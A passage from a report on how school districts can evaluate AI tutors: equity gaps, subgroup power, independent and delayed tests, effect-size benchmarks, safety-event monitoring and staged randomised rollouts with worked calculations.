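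Dang and Nguyen tested part of this idea in a first-year economics course at a British university. In 2024–25, students received AI-generated podcasts, lists of questions and study guides for the second half of the course only, all checked by a tutor they knew. The previous year's students received none. The researchers measured how the difference in exam marks between the two halves changed from one year to the next.

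Marks for the half with the checked materials were 2.34 out of 50 higher than expected, and about three-quarters of this gain came from the bottom fifth of marks. The share of marks below 60%, a boundary many British employers use to screen graduates, was 24.7 percentage points lower than expected. Checking the materials took the tutor about two and a half hours over five weeks.

The result is weaker than it looks because nearly half of the 24.7 points comes from a rise in low marks in the half of the course without the materials. The share of marks below 60% rose from 7.1% to 18.8% in that half, and fell from 23.5% to 10.6% in the half with the materials. Students may have moved revision time from one half to the other. The study had only 85 students in each year, and no group received unchecked materials, so it can't show that the checking made the difference. Ready-made study guides might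 help weaker students whoever checks them.

The idea also doesn't fully explain why strong pupils gained more in Sierra Leone. Pupils there had few answers to copy or accept without checking, because only 2.1% of Gemini's messages gave a direct solution. Only about 5% of the conversations, weighted by length, were mainly attempts to get one. Withholding answers may prevent the kind of harm GPT Base did in Turkey, but it doesn't ensure that weak and strong pupils gain equally.

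### How use and effect combine

Unequal use can widen a gap as easily as unequal benefit can. Call the advantaged pupils A and the disadvantaged pupils D. Let u be the share of a group that uses the tutor, and e the average effect on those users. If the tutor does nothing for pupils who don't use it, the average gain across the whole group is u × e, which is the intent-to-treat effect. The change in the gap is then

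change in gap = uA·eA − uD·eD = (uA − uD)·eA + uD·(eA − eD)

The term (uA − uD)·eA is the part that comes from advantaged pupils using the tutor more, and it corresponds to incidence in the pandemic losses. The term uD·(eA − eD) is the part that comes from the tutor helping its advantaged users more, and it corresponds to impact. The following example uses invented figures.

| | Advantaged pupils | Disadvantaged pupils |
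|---|---|---|
| Share using the tutor (u) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Effect on users (e) | 0.15 SD | 0.10 SD |
| Average gain across the group (u × e) | 0.09 SD | 0.04 SD |

Both groups gain, but the gap between them widens by 0.05 SD. Unequal use accounts for 0.03 SD of the increase (0.2 × 0.15), and unequal effects account for 0.02 SD (0.4 × 0.05).

Equal use would remove 0.03 SD of the widening only if advantaged pupils used the tutor less. If a district instead raised use among disadvantaged pupils from 40% to 60%, they would gain another 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02 SD, and the gap would still be 0.03 SD wider than before the tutor was introduced. Even this assumes that the new users would benefit as much as the existing ones. The tutor would have to work better for disadvantaged pupils to remove the rest of the widening.

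The two terms can also have opposite signs. In the earlier example of on-demand tutoring, the larger effect on weaker pupils narrowed the gap by 0.006 SD, but their lower use widened it by 0.012 SD. A district that measured the effect only on users would have thought the service was narrowing the gap.

*Artificial advantage* (2025), a report by the Sutton Trust, a British social mobility charity, describes an emerging gap between types of school in how well staff are trained and prepared for AI. An AI tutor may therefore reach fewer disadvantaged pupils, and those pupils' teachers may be less able to help them use it well.

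### Is a wider gap a harm if everyone gains?

In the example, disadvantaged pupils end up 0.04 SD better off with the tutor than without it. If the district withdrew the tutor, the gap would narrow only because everyone learned less, including the pupils the district was trying to protect, and their parents could reasonably object. The PISA 2025 results also showed that a smaller gap isn't always good news.

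But scores also rank pupils against each other. Selective schools and popular university courses have a limited number of places, so a pupil who gains 0.04 SD while most rivals gain 0.09 SD may lose a place they would otherwise have won. Teachers may also pitch lessons to the class as a whole, so those who gained least could find them harder to follow. The widening isn't trivial, since it is a little under a third of the 0.168 SD by which the maths gap between American high-poverty and low-poverty schools grew during the pandemic.

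If the district could have raised disadvantaged pupils' scores by more than 0.04 SD by spending the same money and staff time on human tutoring, those pupils have missed out, even though the AI tutor helped them.

Whether disadvantaged pupils gain therefore depends on the comparison. They have learned more than they would have with no tutor, but they may have lost out compared with the best alternative or with the pupils they compete against. A district can accept both points by counting the wider gap as a distributional harm, where some groups lose or fall further behind even if the average holds or rises, without treating it as a reason to take the tutor away. It would then look for changes that help disadvantaged pupils more, such as offering the tutor first to the schools that need it most. The Sutton Trust similarly recommends that pilots of AI tools give priority to disadvantaged pupils.

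But if the weaker group's own scores fall, both arguments count against the tutor. If Gemini did set grade 7 pupils back, the average gain across both grades does not justify using it in grade 7.

### Testing for unequal gains

To find unequal gains, a district can estimate the tutor's effect separately for high-poverty and low-poverty schools, and for pupils with low and high starting scores. It should group pupils using information from before the lottery, because the tutor could influence who ends up in groups based on usage or final scores.

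Researchers can also compare the whole spread of final scores with and without the tutor, for example by checking whether the tenth percentile (the score that 10% of pupils fall below) rose as much as the middle score, or whether fewer pupils fell below a pass mark. Dang and Nguyen recommend that evaluations always report the share of students below key grade boundaries, the change in the spread of marks, and the effect at different points of the distribution. In their study, the average gain became too uncertain to distinguish from zero when they removed a few of the lowest marks, but the fall in the share of students below 60% remained.

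A higher tenth percentile among tutored pupils doesn't prove that the weakest pupils gained, because the pupils who score lowest with the tutor may not be those who would have scored lowest without it. The tutor could help some weak pupils a lot and lower the scores of some average ones. Comparing tutored and untutored pupils with similar starting scores helps detect this.

The district should choose a few ways to group pupils before it sees any results. If a tutor works equally well for everyone and researchers test ten separate groupings, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, they have about a 40% chance of finding at least one difference that isn't real. With three groupings, the chance is about 14%. *Bridging the Gap* (Goel, 2026), the registration of a large trial of Eedi's AI tutor in English schools during 2026–27, names three groupings in advance: family income, starting attainment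 and year group. The trial's main outcomes include both the average effect and the difference in effect between low-income pupils and others.

### How many pupils does the test need?

Comparing the tutor's effect on two groups takes far more pupils than estimating its average effect. Suppose 1,600 pupils take part, a lottery gives half of them the tutor, and scores have a standard deviation, and so a variance, of 1. The average score of n pupils then has a variance of 1/n, and the difference between two groups' averages has a variance equal to the sum of their variances.

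- For the average effect, we compare 800 pupils with the tutor and 800 without. The variance is 1/800 + 1/800 = 1/400.
- For the effect within one half of the pupils, such as those with low starting scores, we compare 400 with 400. The variance is 1/400 + 1/400 = 1/200.
- For the difference between the effects in the two halves, the variance is 1/200 + 1/200 = 1/100.

If half of pupils are disadvantaged, the estimated difference in effect between them and other pupils has four times the variance of the estimated average effect. Variance shrinks in proportion to the number of pupils, so a district needs 6,400 pupils to measure the difference as precisely as it could measure the average with 1,600. If only a fifth are disadvantaged, it needs 10,000.

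Those multiples apply when the difference between groups is as large as the average effect, but it is often smaller. In the worked example, with two groups of equal size, the average gain is 0.065 SD and the difference is 0.05 SD, so detecting the difference would take nearly seven times as many pupils as detecting the average gain.

A trial of Medly, an AI tutor for GCSE science, was too small to show whether disadvantaged pupils gained as much as others. GCSEs are the exams that English pupils take at about 16. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) describes how pupils were randomly assigned to four weeks of revision with Medly or by themselves. Of the 929 pupils who took the first test, 644 took the second. Those offered Medly scored 2.56 marks out of 35 higher, with a plausible range of 1.39 to 3.73. The estimated difference in effect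 between disadvantaged pupils and others was 0.57 marks, but its plausible range ran from 2.25 marks in one direction to 3.39 in the other. Medly may have helped both groups equally or helped one far more, so a supplier shouldn't describe the small estimated difference as evidence that its tutor is fair.

### Groups in the same schools

These calculations assume that the lottery assigns pupils individually. If it assigns whole schools or year groups, the difference between disadvantaged and advantaged pupils' gains can be much easier to detect, provided that each school or year group contains both kinds of pupil. Suppose a school with the tutor has an excellent maths department that adds three marks to every pupil's score. Those marks look like a benefit of the tutor, so they distort the average effect. But they cancel out when researchers compare disadvantaged with advantaged pupils, because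 both groups receive them. If nearly all the disadvantaged pupils attend one school and the advantaged pupils another, only one group receives the extra marks, so they do not cancel out.

Goel's registration gives enough detail to estimate how much this matters. The trial assigns whole year groups by lottery, 84 of them in 28 schools. On its most favourable assumptions, the smallest true average effect it would be likely to find is 0.166 SD. On the same assumptions, the smallest detectable difference in effect between low-income pupils and other pupils would be about 0.06 SD if half the pupils in every year group came from low-income families, and about 0.33 SD if low-income pupils were all in separate year groups.

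The 0.06 figure is optimistic because it rests on the assumption that the gap between low-income pupils and their classmates is otherwise the same in every year group. It is still a good reason to recruit schools with a mix of pupils and to record each pupil's family income or starting score.

But comparisons within schools would not show that a tutor works worse for everyone in high-poverty schools, just as they would have missed much of the pandemic loss. A district would have to compare high-poverty schools with low-poverty ones, which takes about four times as many schools as measuring an average effect of the same size. Few districts have that many, so most would have to pool their results with other districts testing the same tutor.

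## Which outcomes should be measured, and when?

Districts can pool their results only if they measure the same outcomes. The best main measure of an AI tutor is a test that the supplier did not write and that pupils take unaided, because districts want pupils who can do more by themselves.

Results from such a test take a term or more to arrive, so the district also needs quicker measures. These can justify pausing a rollout or fixing a problem, but not expanding the rollout, because several of them would look good even in a school where pupils copied every answer. The table ranks the measures roughly by how closely they track learning.

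| Measure | What it catches | When results arrive | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided standard test, not written by the supplier | Whether pupils know more of the subject | After a term to a year | Too broad to pick up the effect of a short pilot |
| Delayed unaided test | Learning that fades | Two to four weeks after the teaching | Pupils may use other AI in the meantime |
| Questions of an unfamiliar kind (transfer) | Methods that pupils have copied or memorised | With either test | People disagree about what counts as unfamiliar |
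| Attendance, and pupils with no test score | Pupils drifting away from school | Daily, and at each test | Illness and much else also affect it |
| Time on task, and share of pupils never using the tutor | Whether the tutor had a chance to work | Weekly | Minutes don't show what pupils did |
| Teacher time | Hidden costs and savings | After a few weeks | Teachers may save time by preparing worse lessons |
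| Motivation and self-judgement | Lost interest, overconfidence | Each term | Pupils may like a tool because it makes work easy |
| Safety events | Harmful replies, signs of dependence | The same day | The count depends on how hard anyone looks |
| Practice scores, log-ins and satisfaction surveys | Faults in the product | At once | Can rise while learning falls |

Safety events rank low among the outcomes only because they don't measure learning. One seriously harmful reply can justify a pause regardless of test scores, and a later section covers the thresholds for pausing.

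### Tests that the supplier didn't write

Effects look much larger on tests written by the people behind a programme. *How methodological features affect effect sizes in education* (Cheung and Slavin, 2016) compared 645 studies of reading, maths and science programmes and found effects about twice as large on experimenters' own tests as on independent ones. According to *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions* (Kraft, 2020), effects on tests close to the taught material are often two to four times as large as on broad state tests.

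Effects look larger on narrow tests partly because the scores have a smaller SD. Suppose a tutor helps the average pupil get one more equation question right. A ten-question quiz on equations might have an SD of 2.5 marks, so the gain is 0.4 SD. An annual maths test with 50 questions, ten of them on equations, might have an SD of 10 marks, so the same gain is 0.1 SD. Both figures are correct, but the second is more relevant to the district because it is responsible for the whole subject.

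The rest of the gap is harder to justify. Wolf analysed studies from the What Works Clearinghouse, the US Education Department's collection of reviewed research, and found larger effects on tests whose makers might have a stake in the programme. Neither study quality nor how well schools carried out the programmes explained the difference. The two kinds of test seemed to measure skills that overlap only a little, so a gain on the supplier's test is a poor guide to gains on independent tests. *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes* analyses pupils' answers to individual questions in 30 studies and attributes over a third of the gap to differences in a programme's effect from one question to the next.

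An independent test can also miss real learning. An eight-week pilot on equations might teach them well but barely raise annual maths scores. A district can add a short unaided test on the topics taught, provided it commits beforehand to basing expansion only on the broad test. If pupils gain only on the short test, the pilot may have been too brief or the gain too narrow, and a longer trial in the same schools would help show which.

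### Computer-adaptive tests

MAP Growth and Renaissance's STAR Maths are computer-adaptive tests, which adjust their questions to a pupil's earlier answers. Aston and colleagues used STAR Maths to evaluate Maths-Whizz, and Eedi Labs chose it for its second trial, which began with 1,525 pupils instead of the planned 1,200, according to Eedi's *Launched*.

The pupil starts with a question of middling difficulty. A right answer brings a harder question and a wrong answer an easier one, and after each answer the program updates its estimate of the pupil's level. A common formula puts the pupil's ability, a, and the question's difficulty, d, on one scale:

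chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

When a equals d, the chance of a right answer, p, is 50%. The information the program gains from a question is proportional to p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.0475 when p is 95%. A question that the pupil will almost certainly get right therefore gives about a fifth as much information as one at the right level.

A fixed test for 12-year-olds has few useful questions for a pupil working three years behind, who could make real progress and still get nearly everything wrong. The Center for Global Development, an American research institute, describes a similar problem in reading, where a fluency test may miss progress among children still learning letters and sounds. Adaptive tests, which match questions to each pupil's level, suit trials of AI tutors partly because a district most needs to watch its weakest pupils.

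Test scores are too noisy to judge one pupil's progress. Kraft cites research in which measurement error accounted for 17% of the variance in test scores but 84% of the variance in pupils' gains between tests. When one pupil's score jumps between September and January, the jump may well be luck. The errors largely cancel out when scores are averaged over hundreds of pupils.

A test written by an outside organisation isn't necessarily independent of the tutor. In Tennessee, for example, Khan Academy's software used MAP Growth scores to choose pupils' exercises. Pupils sit adaptive tests on a computer, so schools need a supervisor and a locked browser to stop them using other AI.

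### What counts as a large effect?

Researchers still often use the psychologist Jacob Cohen's thresholds, which class an effect of 0.2 SD as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. Cohen based them on a handful of laboratory experiments, mostly with undergraduates. Kraft proposed new thresholds based on 747 randomised trials of school programmes that used standardised tests, classing effects below 0.05 SD as small, those from 0.05 to just under 0.20 as medium, and those of 0.20 or more as large.

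The median effect in those trials was 0.10 SD, but it was 0.24 SD in trials with 100 pupils or fewer and 0.03 SD in trials with more than 2,000. Kraft therefore regards 0.10 to 0.15 SD as large when it comes from a big trial that registered its plans in advance and used a broad test. By that standard, the Tennessee gain of about 0.06 SD a year is respectable, if it is real. A district that demanded 0.3 SD because small trials have reported it would reject almost every effective school programme.

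Many education programmes have little or no effect. Kraft (2023), in *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most*, found that 36% of effects in trials of education programmes were below 0.05 SD, and suspects that many more failures are never published.

Even so, SDs don't make trials perfectly comparable. Rossiter, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Comparability Among Standardised Effect Sizes*, looked at reading programmes in low- and middle-income countries. A gain of one word per minute equalled between 0.03 and 0.55 SD, depending largely on the test and on how widely the children's scores were spread. Only 23% of the papers gave the raw gain as well as the SD figure. A district can easily publish both, for example "two more marks out of 100, or 0.1 SD".

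### Why "months of progress" misleads

Suppliers and research bodies often convert effects from standard deviations into months of extra learning. The Education Endowment Foundation does this to help schools interpret its results, as it explains in Tes' *The EEF view*. The conversion divides the effect by the amount pupils normally learn in a year, so the result depends on how much learning is assumed to be normal.

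Google described a gain of 0.258 SD in Sierra Leone as 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra learning. Eedi described a gain of 0.30 SD, in a two-year trial of its maths platform without the AI tutor, as around four months of extra learning. Google's conversion implies that pupils in poorer countries gain about 0.15 to 0.2 SD a year, while Eedi's, which follows the Education Endowment Foundation's method, implies about 0.9 SD a year. Kraft estimates that pupils progress by 0.4 SD or less per school year from about age 10. At that rate, Eedi's 0.30 SD would be at least three-quarters of a school year.

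Reporting an effect in months of progress also makes it sound bigger. Lortie-Forgues, Sio and Inglis (2021), in *How should educational effects be communicated to teachers?*, showed 250 teachers in England five descriptions of a maths programme's effect, without telling them that all five represented the same 0.15 SD. When the effect was described as "2 additional months' progress", 71% rated the programme above the midpoint of the effectiveness scale, compared with only 20% when it was described as a rise in the average score from 105.0 to 106.1 out of 120.

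Teachers find months of learning easy to understand, which NWEA's *Learning during COVID-19* calls a real advantage, though it considers the drawbacks serious. RAND's *Research Rigor Is Undermined by Translating Into Years of Learning* (2019) suggests alternatives, including the change in a pupil's percentile and the chance of scoring above a set mark. The teachers in the English study thought the pass rate was at least as informative as months. For the same 0.15 SD, the pass rate rose from 79% to 83.2%.

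### Tests weeks later and questions of a new kind

Pupils can pass a quiz using a method they will forget within weeks. Kraft advises readers to expect larger effects straight after a programme than later, and the Middlebury students' advantage shrank by a quarter within a week.

The Education Endowment Foundation plans to run three randomised trials of how AI affects learning in English secondary schools in spring and summer 2027, and two of them will test pupils at least a week after they study. The Behavioural Insights Team, a research company, will study science revision with pupils aged 14 and 15. Some will revise with Microsoft's Copilot or Google's Gemini, either in its ordinary mode or in one that guides them, and others without AI. All of them will take an unaided test one to two weeks later. A team led by the University of Leeds will teach biology to pupils aged 13 and 14 with and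 without AI tools, and test what they have learned and retained around three weeks later. In the third trial, the research company Verian will compare six weeks of maths homework using Gemini's Guided Learning with the usual homework, and test pupils in class.

The Education Endowment Foundation's *The impact of Generative AI (GenAI) on learning and cognition* (2026), the brief for this research, says that most existing studies test pupils straight after a short period of use, or on material close to the product's purpose. The foundation wants to know whether early gains can turn into later losses. A randomised trial by Barcaui (2025) suggests they might. People who had used AI to learn scored 57.5% on a test 45 days later, against 68.5% for those who had not, according to *Cognitive Offloading And AI In Schools*, an article by the tutoring company Third Space Learning.

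A longer delay makes the result harder to interpret, because pupils in both groups may use chatbots at home in the meantime, which makes the groups more alike. The foundation acknowledges in its brief that this is difficult to control. Two to four weeks is a reasonable compromise for a pilot. A year-long trial needs a separate delayed test less, because the June test already covers topics that pupils studied in the autumn.

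The foundation also asked for main outcomes that match the part of learning the AI supports. That suits research into how AI affects memory and understanding, but a district deciding whether to buy a product still needs the broad test.

Transfer means using what you have learned on a problem of a different kind. A pupil who has practised equations such as 3x + 5 = 20 might be asked what one pen costs if three identical pens and a £5 notebook cost £20 in total. The equation is the same, but the pupil has to form it from the description, and one who remembers only the steps for solving it will get stuck.

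In its second trial, Eedi Labs counts a right answer to the next question in the same short quiz as "near-term knowledge transfer". This is quick to measure, but the next question comes soon after the help and covers a related topic. The trial's longer quizzes are a better check, because their eight questions cover what the teacher assigned over the previous four weeks. For the delayed test, a district could ask a few maths teachers to write some unfamiliar questions without knowing which schools have the tutor, and report the scores on those questions separately.

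### Attendance, use and teacher time

Schools record attendance every day, so it is often the earliest sign that pupils are losing interest in lessons. It can also fall because of flu or bad weather, so the district should compare schools with and without the tutor in the same weeks.

Usage data help explain a disappointing test result. Maths-Whizz pupils were supposed to practise for 45 to 60 minutes a week but averaged 32, so the trial measured the effect of less practice than the developers intended. The same average could come from every pupil practising for about half an hour, or from a third practising for 96 minutes and the rest not at all. The share of pupils who never open the tutor distinguishes these cases.

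Measuring use is not a substitute for measuring learning. Classes in Sierra Leone averaged about 15 hours with Gemini, more than the 12 the researchers had asked for, but grade 7 pupils with Gemini ended slightly behind those without it. Google was therefore too generous in writing that such engagement carries "just as much promise" as the gains in test scores.

The licence fee doesn't account for teachers' time. An AI tutor may reduce their marking, but it may also give them chats to read and devices to fix. The Education Endowment Foundation's *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* describes a trial in which teachers using ChatGPT spent 56.2 minutes a week on lesson planning, compared with 81.5 minutes for the others. A panel that didn't know which teachers had used ChatGPT then compared the quality of the lesson resources and found no sign that it had suffered. Without this check, the researchers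 couldn't have told whether teachers had saved time by preparing worse lessons. A district should ask a sample of teachers with and without the tutor to keep a time diary for a few weeks each term, including any time they spend supervising the tutor.

### Figures that can rise while learning falls

A pupil who asks a chatbot for every answer will have high practice scores and many log-ins, and will probably be happy with the product. The Turkish pupils with GPT Base did better in practice but worse in the exam. Practice scores, log-in counts and satisfaction surveys are useful for finding faults, such as an exercise that everyone fails or a school where the software won't load. They are also the easiest figures for a supplier to provide, so a district is likely to see them first and most often.

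Pupils' enthusiasm is also an unreliable guide to learning. In all of Google's focus groups in Sierra Leone, teachers said their classes were keen on the Gemini lessons, but the gains went mainly to the pupils who were strongest at the start.

Motivation is still worth measuring, since a tutor that makes pupils dislike maths could do damage that takes years to show up in test scores. Pupils with Maths-Whizz reported enjoying maths slightly more and being more confident in their ability than pupils without it. Their test scores also rose, so the confidence was probably justified.

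If pupils' confidence rises but their marks don't, that is a warning sign. A simple check is to ask pupils to predict their mark just before the unaided test. If pupils with the tutor expect 70 and get 55, while the others expect 60 and get 55, the tutor has made its users more overconfident, and they may stop studying too soon. The Leeds trial will examine a related skill, how well pupils judge when to hand a task to AI.

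### Harmful replies and signs of dependence

Before launch, the district should write down what counts as a safety event. The list might include sexual content, encouragement of self-harm, requests for personal details and serious factual errors. Pupils won't report every event, so staff need their own way to find them. Reading a random sample of chats every week gives a rate that the district can follow over time. Reports from pupils and teachers reveal the worst cases faster, but the number of reports may rise simply because people have learned how to complain.

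A small pilot can miss rare harms. Eedi reports that the audit in its first trial found no harmful content. If a share p of messages is harmful, the chance of seeing none in n messages is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So even if the auditors had checked all 3,617 messages that LearnLM drafted, they couldn't have ruled out a rate of harmful messages just below roughly one in 1,200. Pupils and Gemini exchanged 113,344 messages over nine weeks in Sierra Leone. If half came from Gemini, a rate of one in 1,200 would have meant nearly 50 harmful replies.

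Dependence is harder to define. One sign is a growing share of chats that open with a request for the answer. Another is a widening gap between pupils' scores with the tutor and their scores on similar questions without it. Some gap is normal, since the tutor is there to help, and it is no cause for concern if unaided scores are rising too. If scores with the tutor rise while unaided scores stay flat or fall, pupils are probably dependent on it.

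### Baselines and missing pupils

American states cancelled their tests in spring 2020, so researchers had to use older scores to estimate what pupils would have learned. A district can avoid this by testing all pupils before launch, preferably before schools know whether they will get the tutor, since that news could affect how hard pupils try. It should also ask then how much pupils already use AI, as the Education Endowment Foundation requires researchers to do in its trials. Otherwise, the district may think it is comparing pupils with and without AI when most pupils in both groups have a chatbot on their phones.

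Testing also has to continue during the change. Some American schools kept using commercial tests through the pandemic, and Renaissance's *How Kids Are Performing* (2021) was the third report in one school year, after those on the autumn and winter. According to the Center for Assessment (2024), Renaissance found in autumn 2020 that pupils were one percentile point below normal in reading but seven below in maths, a pattern that state tests confirmed much later. But Hoover Institution (2021) noted that such testing reached a limited number of schools and didn't match the states' own tests. A district should choose one test and give it every term in all its schools, including those still waiting for the tutor.

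When state tests returned in 2021, many pupils didn't sit them. Only 10% took part in New Mexico and 30% in Oregon, according to the National Education Policy Center (2021). Andrew Ho, a testing expert at Harvard, told Education Week (2021) that anyone who ignored such changes in the tested population was "misinterpreting" the scores. Ho's *Three test-score metrics that all states should report* (2021) proposes three measures to address this, which FutureEd's *A Smart Role for State Standardized Testing in 2021* explains. The "match rate" is the share of pupils with comparable scores from both years. The "fair trend" compares the pupils who took the test with their own earlier scores, and the "equity check" uses the earlier scores of pupils who didn't take it.

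Suppose 100 pupils at a school with the tutor average 50 marks in September, and the 80 who sit the test in June average 58. Those 80 had averaged 54 in September, so they gained four marks. Comparing the two school averages gives a gain of eight instead of four because the June average leaves out 20 weaker pupils, who had averaged 34 in September.

In a trial, the district should calculate the match rate separately for schools with and without the tutor. If 80% of pupils are present for the June test in the tutor schools and 92% in the others, the lottery no longer guarantees a fair comparison, and the difference in attendance is itself a finding. The tutor may have put some pupils off coming to school, or the tutor schools may have had a flu outbreak that week. Staff can contact the missing pupils to find out why they were absent and offer them the test on another day. This works much better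 in June than in September, when some will have changed schools.

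## How should the stages and the randomisation be arranged?

Once a district has chosen its tests, it can introduce an AI tutor in six stages. The early stages are short and are for finding errors and practical problems, while the later ones take a year or more and are for measuring learning. The sizes and conditions below would suit a maths tutor for pupils aged about 11 to 14 in a district with 60 schools. Another district would need to set its own before it starts.

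| Stage | Who takes part | Length | Stage gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench test | No pupils; teachers mark 1,500 replies | Two weeks | No harmful reply and at most three factual errors |
| Supervised pilot | About 100 pupils in four classes | Six weeks | At most one factual error in 500 messages, and most pupils use the tutor every week |
| Lottery between pupils | About 640 pupils | Four to eight weeks, then a delayed test | Pupils with the tutor do at least as well as the others on an unaided topic test |
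| Lottery between schools or year groups | 40 schools | One school year | Average gain of at least 0.05 SD on an independent test, and no clear loss among the weakest pupils |
| Phased launch | The other 40 schools, in groups | Four terms | Results from earlier groups hold up before each new group starts |
| Wide use with a holdout group | Every school, with one year group left out | A year at a time | Pupils with the tutor still do better than those without it |

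The 40 schools in the phased launch are the 20 comparison schools from the trial and the 20 that took no part in it. The first three stages fit into one school year, the trial takes up the second, and the launch runs into the fourth. A tutor that fails a gate can be revised and repeat the stage.

### Bench tests and a supervised pilot

In a bench test, staff send the tutor a set of messages before any pupil uses it, and maths teachers mark the replies. The messages should resemble what pupils really type, which is rarely a tidy textbook question. Oreopoulos and Low paraphrase examples from Tennessee in which one pupil sees no point in retrying a problem they got wrong and another asks for an essay on the history of pizza. The set should also include cases where a pupil insists on a wrong answer or asks for the solution five times in a row.

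If none of 1,500 replies is harmful, the true rate of harmful replies is probably below one in 500. This test can't show whether anyone learns, but staff can repeat it within days whenever the supplier changes the model, so it is the easiest stage to run on every version.

In the pilot, a human tutor reads every message before a pupil sees it, as on Eedi. The district learns how often the AI makes mistakes with real pupils, how long the checking takes and whether the software works on school devices. Logging in, especially on phones, was the clearest practical problem that teachers reported to Harrison and colleagues in the trial of Medly, the science tutor. Pupils should know that software is drafting the replies. Eedi's chat presented the tutor as human, so pupils in the pilot may try less hard, or ask questions more freely, than Eedi's pupils did.

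A pilot of 100 pupils provides almost no evidence about a tutor's effect on learning. Even if a lottery gave half of them the tutor, and earlier scores explained 60% of the variation between pupils, the pilot would be likely to detect only effects of about 0.35 SD or more. So a district shouldn't cancel a tutor because pilot scores dipped slightly, or expand it because they rose.

### A lottery between pupils

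Randomising individual pupils, with 640 pupils and the same earlier scores, lowers the smallest effect the trial is likely to detect to about 0.14 SD. This design is much more precise because both groups attend the same schools, so differences between schools largely cancel out.

The Medly trial is a good model of the procedure. Pupils sat a 30-minute test, and an online platform then randomly assigned them to groups without involving their teacher. Staff set up the accounts so that pupils in the comparison group couldn't open the Medly material on the topic.

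A trial can also randomise individual tutoring sessions, as the first Eedi trial did. This is a quick way to compare two versions of a tutor, but it can't measure their effects on a whole term's learning.

If pupils in the same class are randomised individually, those with the tutor can share its help with those without it, which makes the two groups more alike. *AI-Integrated Learning Management System for Middle School* (2026), a plan for a long study of AI in American schools, favours randomising whole classes or schools for this reason. Randomising individual pupils would also miss any harm from teachers explaining less once everyone had the tutor.

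### A lottery between 40 schools

Suppose 40 schools take part, a lottery gives 20 of them the tutor, and each school tests 60 pupils at the end of the year. Suppose also that pupils' scores have a variance of 1, with 15% of it between schools and 85% between pupils in the same school.

The variance of a school's average score is 0.164, of which 0.15 comes from differences between schools and 0.014 (0.85 ÷ 60) from which pupils happen to be in the school. Averaging over 20 schools divides this by 20, giving 0.0082, and the difference between two such groups has twice that variance, 0.0164. The square root, 0.128 SD, is the standard error, the typical distance between the trial's estimate and the true effect.

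The minimum detectable effect here is about 0.36 SD, which is 2.8 times the standard error. The multiplier is 2.8 because an estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero before researchers treat it as more than luck, and the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that to give the trial an 80% chance of producing such an estimate. *Adequacy radii for stepped-wedge trials with time-varying effects* (Halkiewicz and Alexeev, 2026) gives the sum as 2.8016. With only 40 schools the exact figure is nearer 2.9, which changes the results very little.

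Earlier test scores help a great deal, because researchers can subtract the differences that existed before the tutor arrived. The full formula is:

minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × √( [B × (1 − b) + W × (1 − w) ÷ n] ÷ [J × P × (1 − P)] )

B and W are the shares of variance between and within schools, and b and w are the proportions of each that earlier scores explain. J is the number of schools, P is the share of those schools given the tutor, and n is the number of pupils tested per school. If earlier scores explain 80% of the variance between schools and 60% of it within them, the numerator is 0.15 × 0.2 + 0.85 × 0.4 ÷ 60 = 0.0357, and the denominator is 40 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10. The standard error is about 0.06 and the minimum detectable effect is about 0.17 SD.

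| Design | Pupils tested | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 40 schools, no earlier scores | 2,400 | 0.36 SD |
| 40 schools, with earlier scores | 2,400 | 0.17 SD |
| The same, testing 120 pupils per school | 4,800 | 0.16 SD |
| 80 schools, with earlier scores | 4,800 | 0.12 SD |
| 228 schools, with earlier scores | 13,680 | 0.07 SD |

Testing twice as many pupils in each school barely improves the trial's precision, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from differences between schools. Doubling the number of schools helps much more. If earlier scores explain only half of the variance between schools, less than assumed here, the smallest effect that a trial of 40 schools can reliably detect rises from 0.17 to 0.25 SD.

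Even 0.17 SD is about twice the gain that pupils with Khanmigo made in the second, more successful year of the Tennessee trial (0.084 SD). If an AI tutor truly raised scores by 0.07 SD, a trial in 40 schools would have only about a one-in-five chance of finding it. When it did find the gain, the estimate would be at least 0.12 SD, so the district would expect far too much from the tutor. A disappointing result from 40 schools therefore can't establish that a tutor doesn't work. Large harms are easier to find, and the trial would detect a loss of 0.19 SD about nine times in ten.

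Reliably detecting an effect of 0.07 SD would take about 228 schools, more than most districts have. A district can pool its trial with others or randomise within its schools.

### Randomising year groups

The trial of Maths-Whizz, adaptive maths software for English primary schools, used a lottery to give half of the schools the software for Years 2 and 4 and the other half the software for Years 3 and 5. Year 3 pupils in the first half were the comparison group for Year 3 pupils in the second, and so on for each age. Aston and colleagues call this an "interleaved" design in the trial protocol. Every school got the software for two year groups for £500 instead of the usual £1,875 plus £25 per pupil, so schools had a reason to join whatever the result of the lottery.

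The Education Endowment Foundation's *Maths-Whizz Intelligent Tutoring Programme* reports an average gain of 0.08 SD across the trial's 63 schools, and 0.14 SD for pupils eligible for free school meals. The evaluators had planned for a minimum detectable effect of 0.11 SD. An estimate needs to be about 70% of that (1.96 ÷ 2.8) to be distinguishable from zero, so if the trial was as precise as planned, 0.08 SD is barely large enough. Based on these results, the Foundation named Maths-Whizz a Promising Programme, a status that about 10% of the programmes it evaluates reach.

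The same approach would make the 40-school trial much more precise. The Maths-Whizz evaluation assumed that two-thirds of the apparent variation between schools is really variation between year groups, since a year group usually shares a teacher and a curriculum. On that assumption, if each of the 40 schools gave the tutor to one of two year groups and tested 60 pupils in each, the minimum detectable effect would fall from 0.17 to about 0.10 SD. Part of the improvement comes from testing twice as many pupils, since a lottery between whole schools that tested both year groups would lower it to about 0.13 SD.

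The extra precision of a lottery between year groups improves the decision at the gate. Suppose the district goes ahead if the estimated gain is at least 0.05 SD. With a lottery between schools, a tutor that has no effect has about a 20% chance of passing, and one that truly adds 0.10 SD has about an 80% chance. With a lottery between year groups, the chances are about 8% and 92%.

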